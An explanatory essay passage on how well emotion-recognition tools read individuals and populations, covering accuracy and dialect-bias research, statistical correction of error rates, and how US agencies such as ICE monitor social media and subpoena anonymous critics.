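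Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. A relative who lays on guilt at every visit is manipulative even though the whole family can see it. If secrecy is what makes the influence wrong, companies could fix that with a label saying "you are seeing this because you seem sad", but otherwise the label might change very little.

In both accounts, better maps make manipulation easier to attempt, because a manipulator has to know where the weakness is. Neither account covers how often such attempts succeed.

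### The effects are small

Sceptics focus on the gap between mapping people's emotions and swaying them. Even with an accurate map, someone with bad intentions would still have to get their message to people, hold their attention and overcome what they already believe, while rivals push the other way. Knowing people's moods may help with the timing, but it doesn't remove those obstacles.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown, including the fear that it would tailor falsehoods to each reader. Simon and Altay have since said much the same about elections. They were not writing about emotion maps, and AI models have improved greatly since 2023, so applying their argument to emotional targeting today would require new evidence.

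Sceptics also object that bans could block useful work. A law against inferring emotions from posts would stop an advertiser from looking for lonely teenagers, but it could also stop researchers from using tweets to predict opioid deaths, or health agencies from looking for fear of vaccine side effects. If the harm is speculative and the benefit is not, it makes sense to prohibit particular abuses rather than the method itself.

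The view that the effects are small is reasonable for persuasion, but even a small effect could change the result of a close election. If emotional targeting changed the vote of one person in 200 in an electorate of five million, that would be 25,000 votes, which is more than the margin in some elections. The view is much weaker on surveillance, because a government can use a map to find protesters without persuading them of anything.

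Specialists in AI risk are more worried than the sceptics, though not uniformly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 risks using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Disinformation and influence, a category that also includes surveillance at scale, was among the top three concerns for the next five years for 22.1% of the experts. It ranked third, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%). Picking three risks at random would have given each risk 12.5%.

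The experts did not rate disinformation and influence among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The two rankings are hard to compare because all the experts chose top concerns but rated severity only in their own fields. The categories also overlap. The study's definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion and manipulation, so some of the concern about influence was probably counted there.

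Centralisation of power, the category closest to the worry about who controls emotion maps, ranked high on both lists. The experts gave it an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no new measures. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The experts also weren't judging emotion maps specifically. Their answers are a fair reason to investigate influence and surveillance, but they can't settle the dispute with Simon and Altay, which is about measured effects.

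### What better tools would do to a ban

If a ban exists because the tools don't work, a company whose tools do work has a good argument for lifting it. Prégent calls the AI Act's reasoning "normatively fragile" for this reason. As the tools improve, the protection could weaken while the loss of emotional privacy becomes more serious.

Campaigners could answer that no one will ever be able to prove the tools work, because developers can't check the results against people's actual feelings. EPIC thinks reading emotions from outward signs is probably impossible. But a regulator might well accept close agreement with people's own reports as good enough, much as doctors ask patients to rate their pain, so a ban that depends on the regulator never accepting such evidence is not very secure.

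EPIC also argues that these products harm privacy and autonomy whether or not they work, an objection that would still apply if the tools improved. Campaigners have good reason to lead with inaccuracy, which is easier to demonstrate today, but a law meant to last needs to include the second argument. That argument is also harder to apply, because anyone using it has to explain why an accurate monitor is acceptable beside a dementia patient's bed but not above a cashier's till.

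Inaccurate tools threaten more than the people they misjudge. OpenGlobalRights' *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies* cites the researcher Kate Crawford's comparison of emotion recognition to the polygraph, or lie detector, which is unreliable but can still do serious harm when authorities misuse it. Suspects have reason to fear a polygraph if they think the police will act on the result. An erratic tool may be more intimidating than a precise one. If pupils knew that only shouting set off the microphone, they could avoid shouting, but once they have seen a cough set it off, they may decide to keep quiet altogether. Schneier and Penney list uncertainty among the things that make surveillance more chilling.

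Much of the harm in Prégent's scenarios also comes from people believing the tool. If the minister had felt deep remorse but the phones had wrongly shown 10%, her apology would have failed in the same way, as long as viewers trusted their phones. Accuracy matters more for manipulation and for tracking down individuals, where a wrong reading sends the advert or the police officer to the wrong person. So improving the tools would reduce false accusations, make targeting more effective, and perhaps leave intimidation about the same.

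### Four questions of fact

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy people should give up to prevent overdoses. But the arguments also depend on facts, and evidence can help with these four questions:

1. **How accurately do the tools read a person, and how accurately a population?** If they do badly at both, EPIC's objection is enough for now. If they are poor on individuals but good on averages, a health department could reasonably use a map that no police officer should apply to a suspect.
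2. **How easily can someone get from a map of a group to named people?** If it is easy, the defenders' promise to report results only for groups protects very little.
3. **How much do governments gain?** An authoritarian government already has police, informers and censors. A map adds to the danger if it lets that government do something new, or do the old things far more cheaply.
4. **Does knowing how people feel make it easier to change what they do?** If it hardly does, Simon and Altay's scepticism extends to emotional targeting, and fears of mass manipulation should carry less weight in deciding what to ban. A government could still use the same map to find and punish people.

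## How accurately the tools read a person and a population

To test emotion software, researchers need a correct answer to compare it with. Some ask people how they felt, but most use observers' labels, which capture only the emotion that other people perceive. People's own reports are flawed too, since some people don't notice that they are angry and others can't put it into words, but researchers have nothing better to check against. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that no measurement of the body or brain reliably identifies an emotion. When people get angry, the electrical conductance of their skin may rise, fall or stay the same, so a wristband that measures it can't reliably detect anger.

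### Faces

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise to find out whether each has a recognizable facial expression. For anger, this means asking how often angry people scowl and how often people scowl when they aren't angry.

People often feel an emotion without making the expected face. The review cites a summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. The rest of the time, they might cry, smile or widen their eyes. These studies usually determined what participants felt from their own reports, or from the researchers' assumptions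 about what a film clip or photograph would make people feel.

Nobody has a good figure for how often people scowl for reasons other than anger, such as concentration or confusion, because most studies don't report it. A camera operator would need that figure to judge how often a scowl indicates anger. Suppose that people are angry 5% of the time, and that they scowl in 25% of angry moments and 5% of all others. Only the 25% comes from research; the other two figures are assumptions. Out of 1,000 moments, about 12 would contain an angry scowl and about 48 would contain another kind, so a camera that classified every scowl as anger would be wrong four times out of five. If people scowled in only 1% of their other moments, the camera would be right more than half the time.

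Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. Two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match looked for the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many people take as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled that way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own ratings of their happiness did.

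Psychologists disagree about how to interpret such numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. The intensity of the feeling and of the expression correlated at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably appear on the face. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a strong link, larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a finding about people in general, but one measure then accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other, which is a poor basis for judging an individual.

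Many tests make faces look easier to read than they are, often because they show people a posed photograph and a short list of emotions to choose from. When people can use their own words, they agree much less. The Hadza of Tanzania called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they also called frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces angry. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks give as the expression of fear. These studies tested how people interpret faces, but Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during an emotion.

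Even professional actors don't make a standard face for each emotion. For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Other people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke. The actors' facial expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise.

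The software also makes errors. Programs that detect facial muscle movements agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on clear laboratory photographs, according to Barrett and colleagues, but less than 83% of the time on everyday images in a 2017 competition. Such programs have probably improved since, but detecting scowls more accurately doesn't make a scowl better evidence of anger.

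Barrett and colleagues sum up the problem as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act lists the same shortcomings. They think faces carry some meaning, and suggest that researchers might do better by combining many signals, considering the situation, and learning how each individual behaves. That would require collecting much more data on each individual.

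### Posts, voices and combined signals

In the best test on social media posts, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American users labelled the emotions expressed in 729 of their own recent posts, choosing from 27 emotions or "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post, as did five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The models did better than the strangers, but neither did well. On average across the emotions, 38% of the models' guesses matched an emotion the author had chosen, and the models found 50% of the emotions that authors had chosen. The models' F1 score, which combines these two measures into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.40. Strangers of the author's own age group, sex and race scored 0.32, and other strangers scored 0.28. Telling the models about the author's background helped only slightly.

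These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test was hard because it had 28 options and gave a model no credit for answering "annoyance" when the writer chose "anger". But the writers reported only what they thought their posts expressed, so a test of what they felt might produce lower scores.

Later models also make many mistakes. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 identified emotions correctly 54% of the time in English and 63% in Chinese, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 57% of the time in English and 64% in Chinese. These figures measure agreement with a benchmark's answer key, so they can't be compared directly with the scores based on authors' own labels.

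Analyzing the face and voice as well as the words doesn't remove the difficulty. The system described earlier that takes notes on all three, by Rashno and Zulkernine, scored 52.3 out of 100 on a similar measure with a model of 7 billion parameters, and 54.5 after they improved its instructions. Again, the correct answers were the benchmark's labels, not the speakers' own reports. The system can check that a frame it cites contains a face, or recalculate the pitch of a sentence, but neither check can show whether the speaker was frustrated. Larger models may well score higher, but their scores would still depend on who supplied the correct answers, as do the accuracy figures that vendors, including those in China, advertise.

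### Dialect

Errors do more harm when they fall mainly on one group. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues measured how many features of African American English, such as "they be" for something habitual, appeared in each of 2.7 million tweets sent from the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. They had people label 875 of the tweets for emotion. For the tweets with many such features, they counted only the labels of three African American speakers of the dialect. These labels are still observers' judgements, but the observers know that "you're a fool" can be friendly teasing.

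SpanEmo, a classifier that social scientists often use, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. Some of these errors arose because the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of only 0.05. But the low threshold doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of tweets, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which gave its labels directly, had a gap too. It made far fewer false alarms overall, but it made 2.8 times as many per tweet in the dialect as in general American English, and it missed joy four times as often in the dialect. With a related model that a company had trained on more diverse writing, the ratio for anger fell only to 2.6.

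Swearing explains part of this. The models, like the annotators who didn't speak the dialect, associated its profanity with emotion much more than its speakers did. The models' labels also usually matched the outsiders' labels better than the speakers', so an outsider checking the output might approve it.

On the map, SpanEmo also found more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, with a correlation of 0.27. This alone doesn't prove an error, since those residents may have had more to be angry about. But with such different error rates, the map would show extra anger there even if those residents were no angrier than others.

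### Counties

Software that reads individuals poorly can still produce an accurate map if its errors cancel out. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test of this. It compared more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 with 1.73 million answers to Gallup's well-being survey, in which people rated their own lives. The comparison covered 1,208 US counties, each with at least 300 survey respondents.

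Counties that scored as happier on two of the most popular word lists tended to have residents who were less satisfied with their lives. The correlation between score and life satisfaction was −0.27 for the Hedonometer's list and −0.21 for the positive words in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a set of word lists.

A few common words caused most of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive LIWC words in the tweets, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. "Lol" can also signal irony or flirting. Removing those three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, and removing 15 words changed the Hedonometer's from −0.07 to 0.16. Both correlations were then positive, but weak.

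Trained models did much better. The best ones, which Jaidka and colleagues trained on the counties' tweets and Gallup results, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. A model trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 worked almost as well on tweets from 2015 and 2016. No method estimated worry well.

However, these models probably do this partly by detecting prosperity. Words such as "taxes" and "mortgages" count as signs of a satisfied county because prosperous people write about them. An index of income and education correlated with life satisfaction at 0.59, about as well as the best models did, and most of the correlations shrank once the researchers adjusted for it. Some models still captured something about happiness beyond income. Such a model may be good enough for a ministry that wants to estimate life satisfaction where it has no survey, but it would be less useful for detecting that a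 rich suburb had become angry.

Jaidka and colleagues also tested the same kinds of methods on 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the survey questions themselves. The correlations with their answers were all below 0.25, which suggests that language useful for measuring a county is of very little use for measuring any one person in it.

### Days and weeks

A map can also track changes in one population over time. Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, compared about 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey in which some 2,000 people reported their own emotions. They published their predictions in advance and tested them on a first period, up to October 2020, and then on the following months. They used word lists and a trained classifier, and gave men and women equal weight because men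 had written 64% of the tweets whose author's gender was known. The correlations were:

| Emotion in the survey | Word list, first period | Word list, later period | Classifier, first period | Classifier, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The tweet measure of sadness still agreed well with the survey after the first period, but the measure of fear did not. This is probably because the first period included the start of the pandemic, when fear rose so sharply that almost any method would have detected it. Garcia and colleagues found that two sets of weekly US election polls correlated with each other at 0.66 for support for Joe Biden and 0.53 for Donald Trump, so the better tweet measures agreed with the survey about as well as one poll agrees with another.

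An overlapping team got a closer match in Austria. In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) asked readers of the newspaper Der Standard about their mood for 20 days in November 2020 and received 268,128 answers. The daily share of answers reporting a good mood correlated at 0.93 with the tone of some 452,000 posts in the newspaper's forum. The correlation with Austrian tweets was 0.63, and it rose to 0.90 when the researchers compared each day's survey with the next day's tweets. They tried that shift after seeing the data, so 0.63 is the fairer test. With only 20 days of data, the true correlation for Twitter could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.26 and 0.84.

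These correlations are higher than those of the word lists in the American county study. One reason may be that, as Pellert and colleagues suggest, posts reflect passing moods better than slow-changing things like life satisfaction. Another likely reason is that a country's slang changes little from one week to the next. If Austrians use a misleading word equally often every day, it raises every day's score by the same amount and doesn't affect the changes between days. But if people in Mississippi use the word more than people in Massachusetts, it can reverse the two states' ranking.

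A high correlation also doesn't show that the percentages are right. Two estimates of sadness can rise and fall together even when one is around 10% and the other around 30%.

Some newer studies use language models to check older tools. *Partisan and Geographic Variation in Emotional Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination* scored posts with a word list, then compared the results on 28,075 posts with those of a trained classifier and Meta's Llama 3.3. The estimated reliability of the list ranged from 0.67 for joy to 0.71 for anger. But these estimates measure agreement between programs, so they would rise if all three mistook the same sarcastic joke for joy. Comparisons with what people say they feel, like those in Britain and Austria, are stronger evidence, and today's language models need the same test.

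### Getting the right share from the wrong people

A map-maker who knows how often the software makes mistakes can correct for them without knowing which people it got wrong. Let *a* be the detection rate, the share of angry people whom the software flags as angry. Let *b* be the false-positive rate, the share of everyone else whom it also flags. If *p* is the true share of angry people, then the share it flags is

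q = pa + (1 − p)b

The first term counts the angry people it catches and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 residents are angry, and that the software has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It flags 160 of the angry residents and 80 of the other 800, so q, the share flagged, is 0.24. The correction gives (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.2, which is the true share of angry residents, even though a third of the people flagged aren't angry.

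To estimate *a* and *b*, the map-maker has to ask a sample of residents how they feel and compare their answers with the software's output. The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by *a* − *b*. With the figures above, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes about 1.4 points in the result. For software that flags 30% of angry people and 20% of everyone else, the same error becomes 10 points.

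Tracking change is easier. If the two error rates stay the same from week to week, the change in the flagged share is (a − b) times the true change. The map-maker can then see whether anger is rising without knowing either rate, as long as the software is better than chance.

Suppose a police force uses equally accurate software to look for a rare trait, such as planning an attack, that 1 person in 10,000 has. In a city of a million, 100 people have it, and the software flags 80 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 999,900, which is 99,990 people. Of the 100,070 people flagged, only about 1 in 1,250 has the trait.

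Better software would help, but even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the list would contain about 1,080 people, of whom 1 in 13 or 14 would have the trait. For half of the flagged people to have it, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 person in 12,500. Running a second program as accurate as the original would cut the first list to about 10,000 people, of whom 1 in 157 would have the trait. This assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes, and they would do worse if both misread the same sarcasm or dialect.

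The software can't map rare traits accurately either. In the example, it flags 10.007% of the city when the true share is 0.01%. If the map-maker thinks the false-positive rate is 9.9% when it is 10%, the corrected share is about 0.15%, or 15 times the true share. So this kind of software can map common feelings such as sadness or annoyance, but it can't estimate how many would-be attackers live in a district.

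How much the false alarms matter also depends on what the customer does with the list. In the town of 1,000, two thirds of the flagged people really are angry, compared with one fifth of the whole town. The list would be a very poor basis for arrests, but an advertiser who wants to reach people in a bad mood loses very little by showing the advert to some contented ones.

### When the correction fails

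The correction assumes that the software has the same error rates everywhere, and the Los Angeles results show that it can be badly wrong when they differ. Suppose that 10% of the tweets in each of two districts are angry, and that SpanEmo detects 80% of these, close to its average for all emotions. People in the first district write in general American English, and people in the second write entirely in African American English. If the false-positive rates are 25% in the first and 60% in the second, the software would label 30.5% of the first district's tweets and 62% of the second's as angry. Correcting both figures with the first district's error rates would give the right answer, 10%, for the first district but 67% for the second. Real neighbourhoods are more mixed, so the gap would usually be smaller. Measuring the error rates separately for each group would fix the problem, but it requires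 enough labelled posts from every group and people who understand those posts.

Sarcasm causes a similar problem over time. Someone whose train is cancelled may write "Great service as always", and software that relies on a word list will count this as happy. If people became more sarcastic when the trains got worse, the software would miss more of their anger, and error rates measured in a quiet month would be wrong for a bad one. Language models can catch many sarcastic posts, but a map-maker would have to test them during a bad month to know how many they catch then.

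Bots add posts that don't express anyone's feelings. Suppose fake accounts make up a tenth of the sample in the town with 20% anger, and the software flags all of them. The flagged share rises from 24% to 31.6%, which the correction turns into an estimate of 31% anger. Garcia and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than 100 followers and any that Twitter had suspended by the time they collected the data. But strict filters can remove useful information. In Austria, the match between tweets and the survey improved from 0.63 to 0.71 when Pellert and colleagues raised the follower limit from 5,000 to 100,000.

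The correction also provides no information about people who don't post. The Austrian results are encouraging because the newspaper invited all its readers to answer the survey, including those without a forum account, and their moods still rose and fell with the forum's. Garcia and colleagues also suggest that Twitter users partly report the feelings of those around them, because tweets with sad words in Britain were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. But both studies took place where people could complain fairly freely. If the angriest people are also the most afraid to post, the people who do post are a poor guide to how the rest feel.

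People may also change what they write once they know about the map. Suppose that half of the angry residents the software would have detected start hiding their anger, perhaps by using code words or posting about football. The detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the flagged share from 24% to 16%. A map-maker who still used the old rates would report that anger had dropped from 20% to less than 9%, when it had not changed. Asking a new sample of residents could reveal the mistake, but only if they trusted whoever was asking enough to answer honestly.

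## How a map of a population becomes a list of people

An emotion map is made from a table of scored posts. Someone with access to that table can sort it by account instead of by district and get a list of the angriest people. A promise to report only on groups therefore protects individuals only as long as whoever holds the table keeps that promise.

### From a score to a file

The map-maker first has to keep the individual records behind the map. Researchers do this to follow the same users over time, and a security agency will also want to read back through the history of anyone who later seems dangerous.

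Someone then has to set a threshold for a closer look. It could be a very low score, ten hostile posts in a month, or a single post that the software labels as a threat. The choice affects who ends up on the list, even if the software is equally accurate on everybody's posts. Suppose it wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless posts as threatening, and one such label is enough to open a file. A harmless person who writes n posts then has this chance of getting a file:

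1 − 0.999ⁿ

Over a year, that comes to about 5% for someone who posts once a week and 65% for someone who posts 20 times a week, assuming that mistakes on different posts are unrelated. The list would fill up with people who post a lot, as activists and journalists tend to do. Requiring several hostile posts would remove many of the mistakes, but the list would still include people who criticise the government every day without threatening anyone.

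An investigator must also link the account to a person's name. Many people post under their real names. For the others, the investigator can match usernames and photographs across platforms, or demand the customer's details from the company that holds them.

Once the agency has a name, it can look up whatever else it holds on that person. FedScoop reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies for a service combining property records, crime data and locations from licence plate readers, with alerts when new information appears. ICE said it needed this to investigate fraud and online crime. The original score hardly matters by this stage, because a person whose joke the software misread has the same kind of file as someone who was serious, and officials who open the file later may never see the joke.

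ICE already has an app that shows potential deportation targets on a map and opens a dossier on each one, although it maps addresses rather than emotions. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes the app, which is called ELITE and made by the data company Palantir. It also scores how likely each address is to be current.

Storing only totals would prevent most of this. A police force that knew only that 140 users in a district were angry couldn't find out who they were. But it also couldn't trace a real threat or correct old figures. One compromise is to delete the posts after a few weeks, once someone has checked them for errors.

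Even totals can reveal how one person feels. Suppose a map shows 12 angry users out of 40 on one block, and 11 out of 39 the day after a resident deletes her account. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows about the deletion can work out that she was angry. The same subtraction works on a group of 100, so a minimum group size doesn't solve the problem by itself. Rounding the figures or adding small random changes would make the subtraction much less revealing.

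### What ICE asked for

In February 2025, The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* described a document setting out the monitoring ICE wanted from a contractor. According to The Independent, ICE had posted the document in November 2024, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration.

ICE gave staff safety as its reason. It said threats against its leaders, employees and buildings had increased over two years, mostly online, and had since led to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025) objected that the document contained no evidence of the increase.

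ICE's request included something close to an emotion map. The agency wanted the contractor to classify social media posts as positive, neutral or negative, and to track how the balance changed by time of day, week and month. Daily, weekly and monthly reports would give the number of negative references to the agency next to the number of threats against its leaders, employees and facilities.

The rest was about individuals. The contractor would identify anyone who had made a threat, and anyone whose language might lead to violence and had reached "a level of concern", which ICE did not define. It would link the person's accounts, find their location, write a psychological profile and recover deleted messages. ICE also wanted facial recognition that could take one photograph and search the internet for everything about the person in it. Within 24 hours of a request, the contractor would supply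 the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, vehicle registration and any criminal history. If it couldn't fully identify someone, it would send what it had, such as a photograph, a possible employer or school, and possible relatives.

ICE asked for counts of negative references to the agency and wanted names only for people it considered threatening. The Intercept went a little further than ICE's text when it wrote that the agency planned to "monitor and locate" negative discussion. But ICE's distinction between critics and threatening people was vague. It listed empathy with a group that has "violent tendencies" among the signs that someone might carry out a threat. It also wanted warnings of possible disruption to its operations, which could include a lawful protest outside an office. And since very few people plan attacks, most of the people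 the software flagged would be harmless, as in the earlier example of a city of a million.

ICE barred the contractor from entering restricted sites, contacting the people it was watching or impersonating anyone, and required it to follow privacy law and accept audits. These rules covered how the contractor got and protected information, but did not limit how many people it could open files on.

### Requests, purchases and use

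ICE had bought this service before, although the request doesn't prove that it did so again. The Intercept found that a nearly identical document from 2020 had led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence contractor in Washington. That contract ran until March 2025, so it covered the whole Biden presidency. It doesn't show how many people Barbaricum identified or what ICE did with their names. An ICE spokesperson told The Intercept that the agency expected to keep up its monitoring. In June 2025 ICE posted another notice, listed by SAM Daily (2025), to find small businesses that could do the work.

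ICE has since bought software on a much larger scale. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* describes a five-year, $5.7 million contract, made public in September 2025, for licences to Zignal Labs. The company advertises that its system analyses more than eight billion posts a day and sends customers selected "detection feeds". The contract costs a little over $1.1 million a year. At the rate Cerina paid, that would buy about 114 million posts, roughly the number Zignal says it analyses in twenty minutes. The records show the purchase but not what ICE searches for. Robinson (2026), in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that ICE uses various technologies to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties.

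There is better evidence that an older system was used. The Intercept reports that the contractor Giant Oak searched for "derogatory" posts about the United States to inform immigration decisions under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained documents about the system through a lawsuit and shared them with 404 Media, a technology news site. The documents describe how the system helped officials decide who could stay in the country. This was a judgement of attitude that could affect a named person's life, but officials already had the person's name and case before they used the software to look for posts.

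The same news site reported in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection, the agency that polices the US border, had bought software from Fivecast that detects "sentiment and emotion" in posts. The agency's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), said it uses such tools to investigate trafficking, cross-border crime and terrorism. This is one of the few known cases of a US agency buying emotion detection in the strict sense. The documents describe what the software can do but don't show that an officer ever acted on an emotion score.

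In March 2021, the Postal Service's Internet Covert Operations Program used AI to follow posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), which argues that Congress should ban such monitoring. Many of the accounts were right-leaning ones on Parler and Telegram. The Postal Service said the programme assesses threats to its workers and buildings. Its inspector general concluded in 2022 that some of the searches had exceeded the service's legal authority because the search terms had no connection with the mail.

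The State Department announced in 2025 that it would use AI to review the social media of student visa holders and would revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, writes that the department already uses such tools in this "catch and revoke" programme, and that it has extended social media screening to visa applicants. Applicants have to identify themselves, so the department starts with a complete list of people and looks for their opinions, and doesn't need a map to find them.

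ICE's newer plans also target individuals without first mapping public emotion. Its draft *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (October 2025) describes analysts who would use social media and other sources to identify and locate people for deportation, on grounds of public safety and national security. 404 Media also obtained a list of surveillance tools available across the agency, which includes social media monitoring, phone location data and tools for undercover work online. An agency with all of these could find people without sentiment scores. The scores would mainly help it choose where to start when it has no suspect and too many posts to read.

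### Hamlet and the council meetings

Companies can make the same kind of table from speech. *Tech firms monitor city council meetings to track data center sentiment* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the startup Hamlet has processed tens of thousands of city council meetings. It collects the videos that local governments publish and tags residents' comments as friendly or hostile to a possible project. Hamlet advertises "community sentiment analysis" to property developers and data-centre companies, and its customers can click a search result to jump to the matching moment in the video.

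Towns publish these recordings so that anyone can watch them. A developer who learns that residents are afraid for their water supply might choose a better cooling system, but the same developer could also use the recordings to find out which residents lead the opposition. Many towns require speakers to state their names, so it would take little work to turn the hostile tag into a list of opponents. There is no public evidence that a customer has used Hamlet against a speaker.

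Two similar projects show how much detail such a map needs. GatherGov analysed 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centres at local meetings since March 2026, and found that 54% were negative, 37% neutral and 9% positive. A company deciding whether to build could learn a good deal from figures like these without seeing any of the speakers. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* goes further and reproduces 10,202 comments word for word, from 906 meetings in 48 states, each with a timestamp and the source video. It also records what speakers said about their own work, which is how it found that union workers were the only group mostly in favour. Visitors can check its claim that 73% of the meetings had no supporters, and can also watch the people who objected.

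### Subpoenas for anonymous critics

People who criticise ICE under a pseudonym are harder to identify, so the government has turned to the platforms. It began with administrative subpoenas, demands for records that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026), by Mario Trujillo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that ICE sent nearly 500 to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, and that DHS sent 21 to Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some of these were routine. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) reports that the government sent hundreds of subpoenas in the past year to identify critics of ICE.

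DHS has often withdrawn these demands when users or platforms objected, and Robinson reports at least six such cases. This protected those users, but a withdrawn subpoena leaves no court ruling for the next person to rely on, and a user who never hears about a demand can't object to it.

Prosecutors then switched to a stronger tool, the grand jury subpoena. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, and prosecutors can issue subpoenas in its name, largely in secret. Just Security explains that anyone who challenges one has to show there is "no reasonable possibility" that the records are relevant to the investigation. That is very difficult for a user who doesn't know what the investigation is about. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) quotes a former federal prosecutor who saw one attempt to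 block such a subpoena in 37 years, and that attempt failed.

Bloomberg Government describes two people whose names, addresses and banking details prosecutors wanted sent to an ICE office. One is a Reddit user whose posts included little more than an expletive about ICE, according to the user's lawyer. The lawyer suspects that another post drew the government's interest. It seemed to refer to the officer who shot the protester Renee Good in Minneapolis and to where that officer had lived. The other person made what their lawyer calls a sarcastic remark on X about donating to the same officer, and included an address already circulating online. Officials say that publishing agents' personal details endangers them and their families. That worry is legitimate when a post includes a home address, but it doesn't explain an interest in people who only swear at the agency.

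The largest challenge became public on 27 November 2026. Four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X are suing in Washington on behalf of everyone affected by what prosecutors call Investigation 18. They have evidence of 35 grand jury subpoenas and believe there are many more. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that one of them wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting in New York involving the agency. Software could easily label that a threat, though most readers would probably take it as rage at an institution. The users' lawyers call the investigation a bad-faith attempt to gather intelligence on dissenters. ICE told Robinson that it is not trying to suppress free speech and that it investigates all credible threats against its employees and their families. The government has until 14 December to reply,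 and the judge will hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

*Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a separate sealed case over another user's identity, in which civil liberties and trade groups have filed a supporting brief.

Nobody has shown that monitoring software picked out any of these posts. An agent might have come across them, or a member of the public might have reported them. But the subpoenas show that the government is willing to demand the names of people who criticise it, so it could realistically identify the person behind an account.

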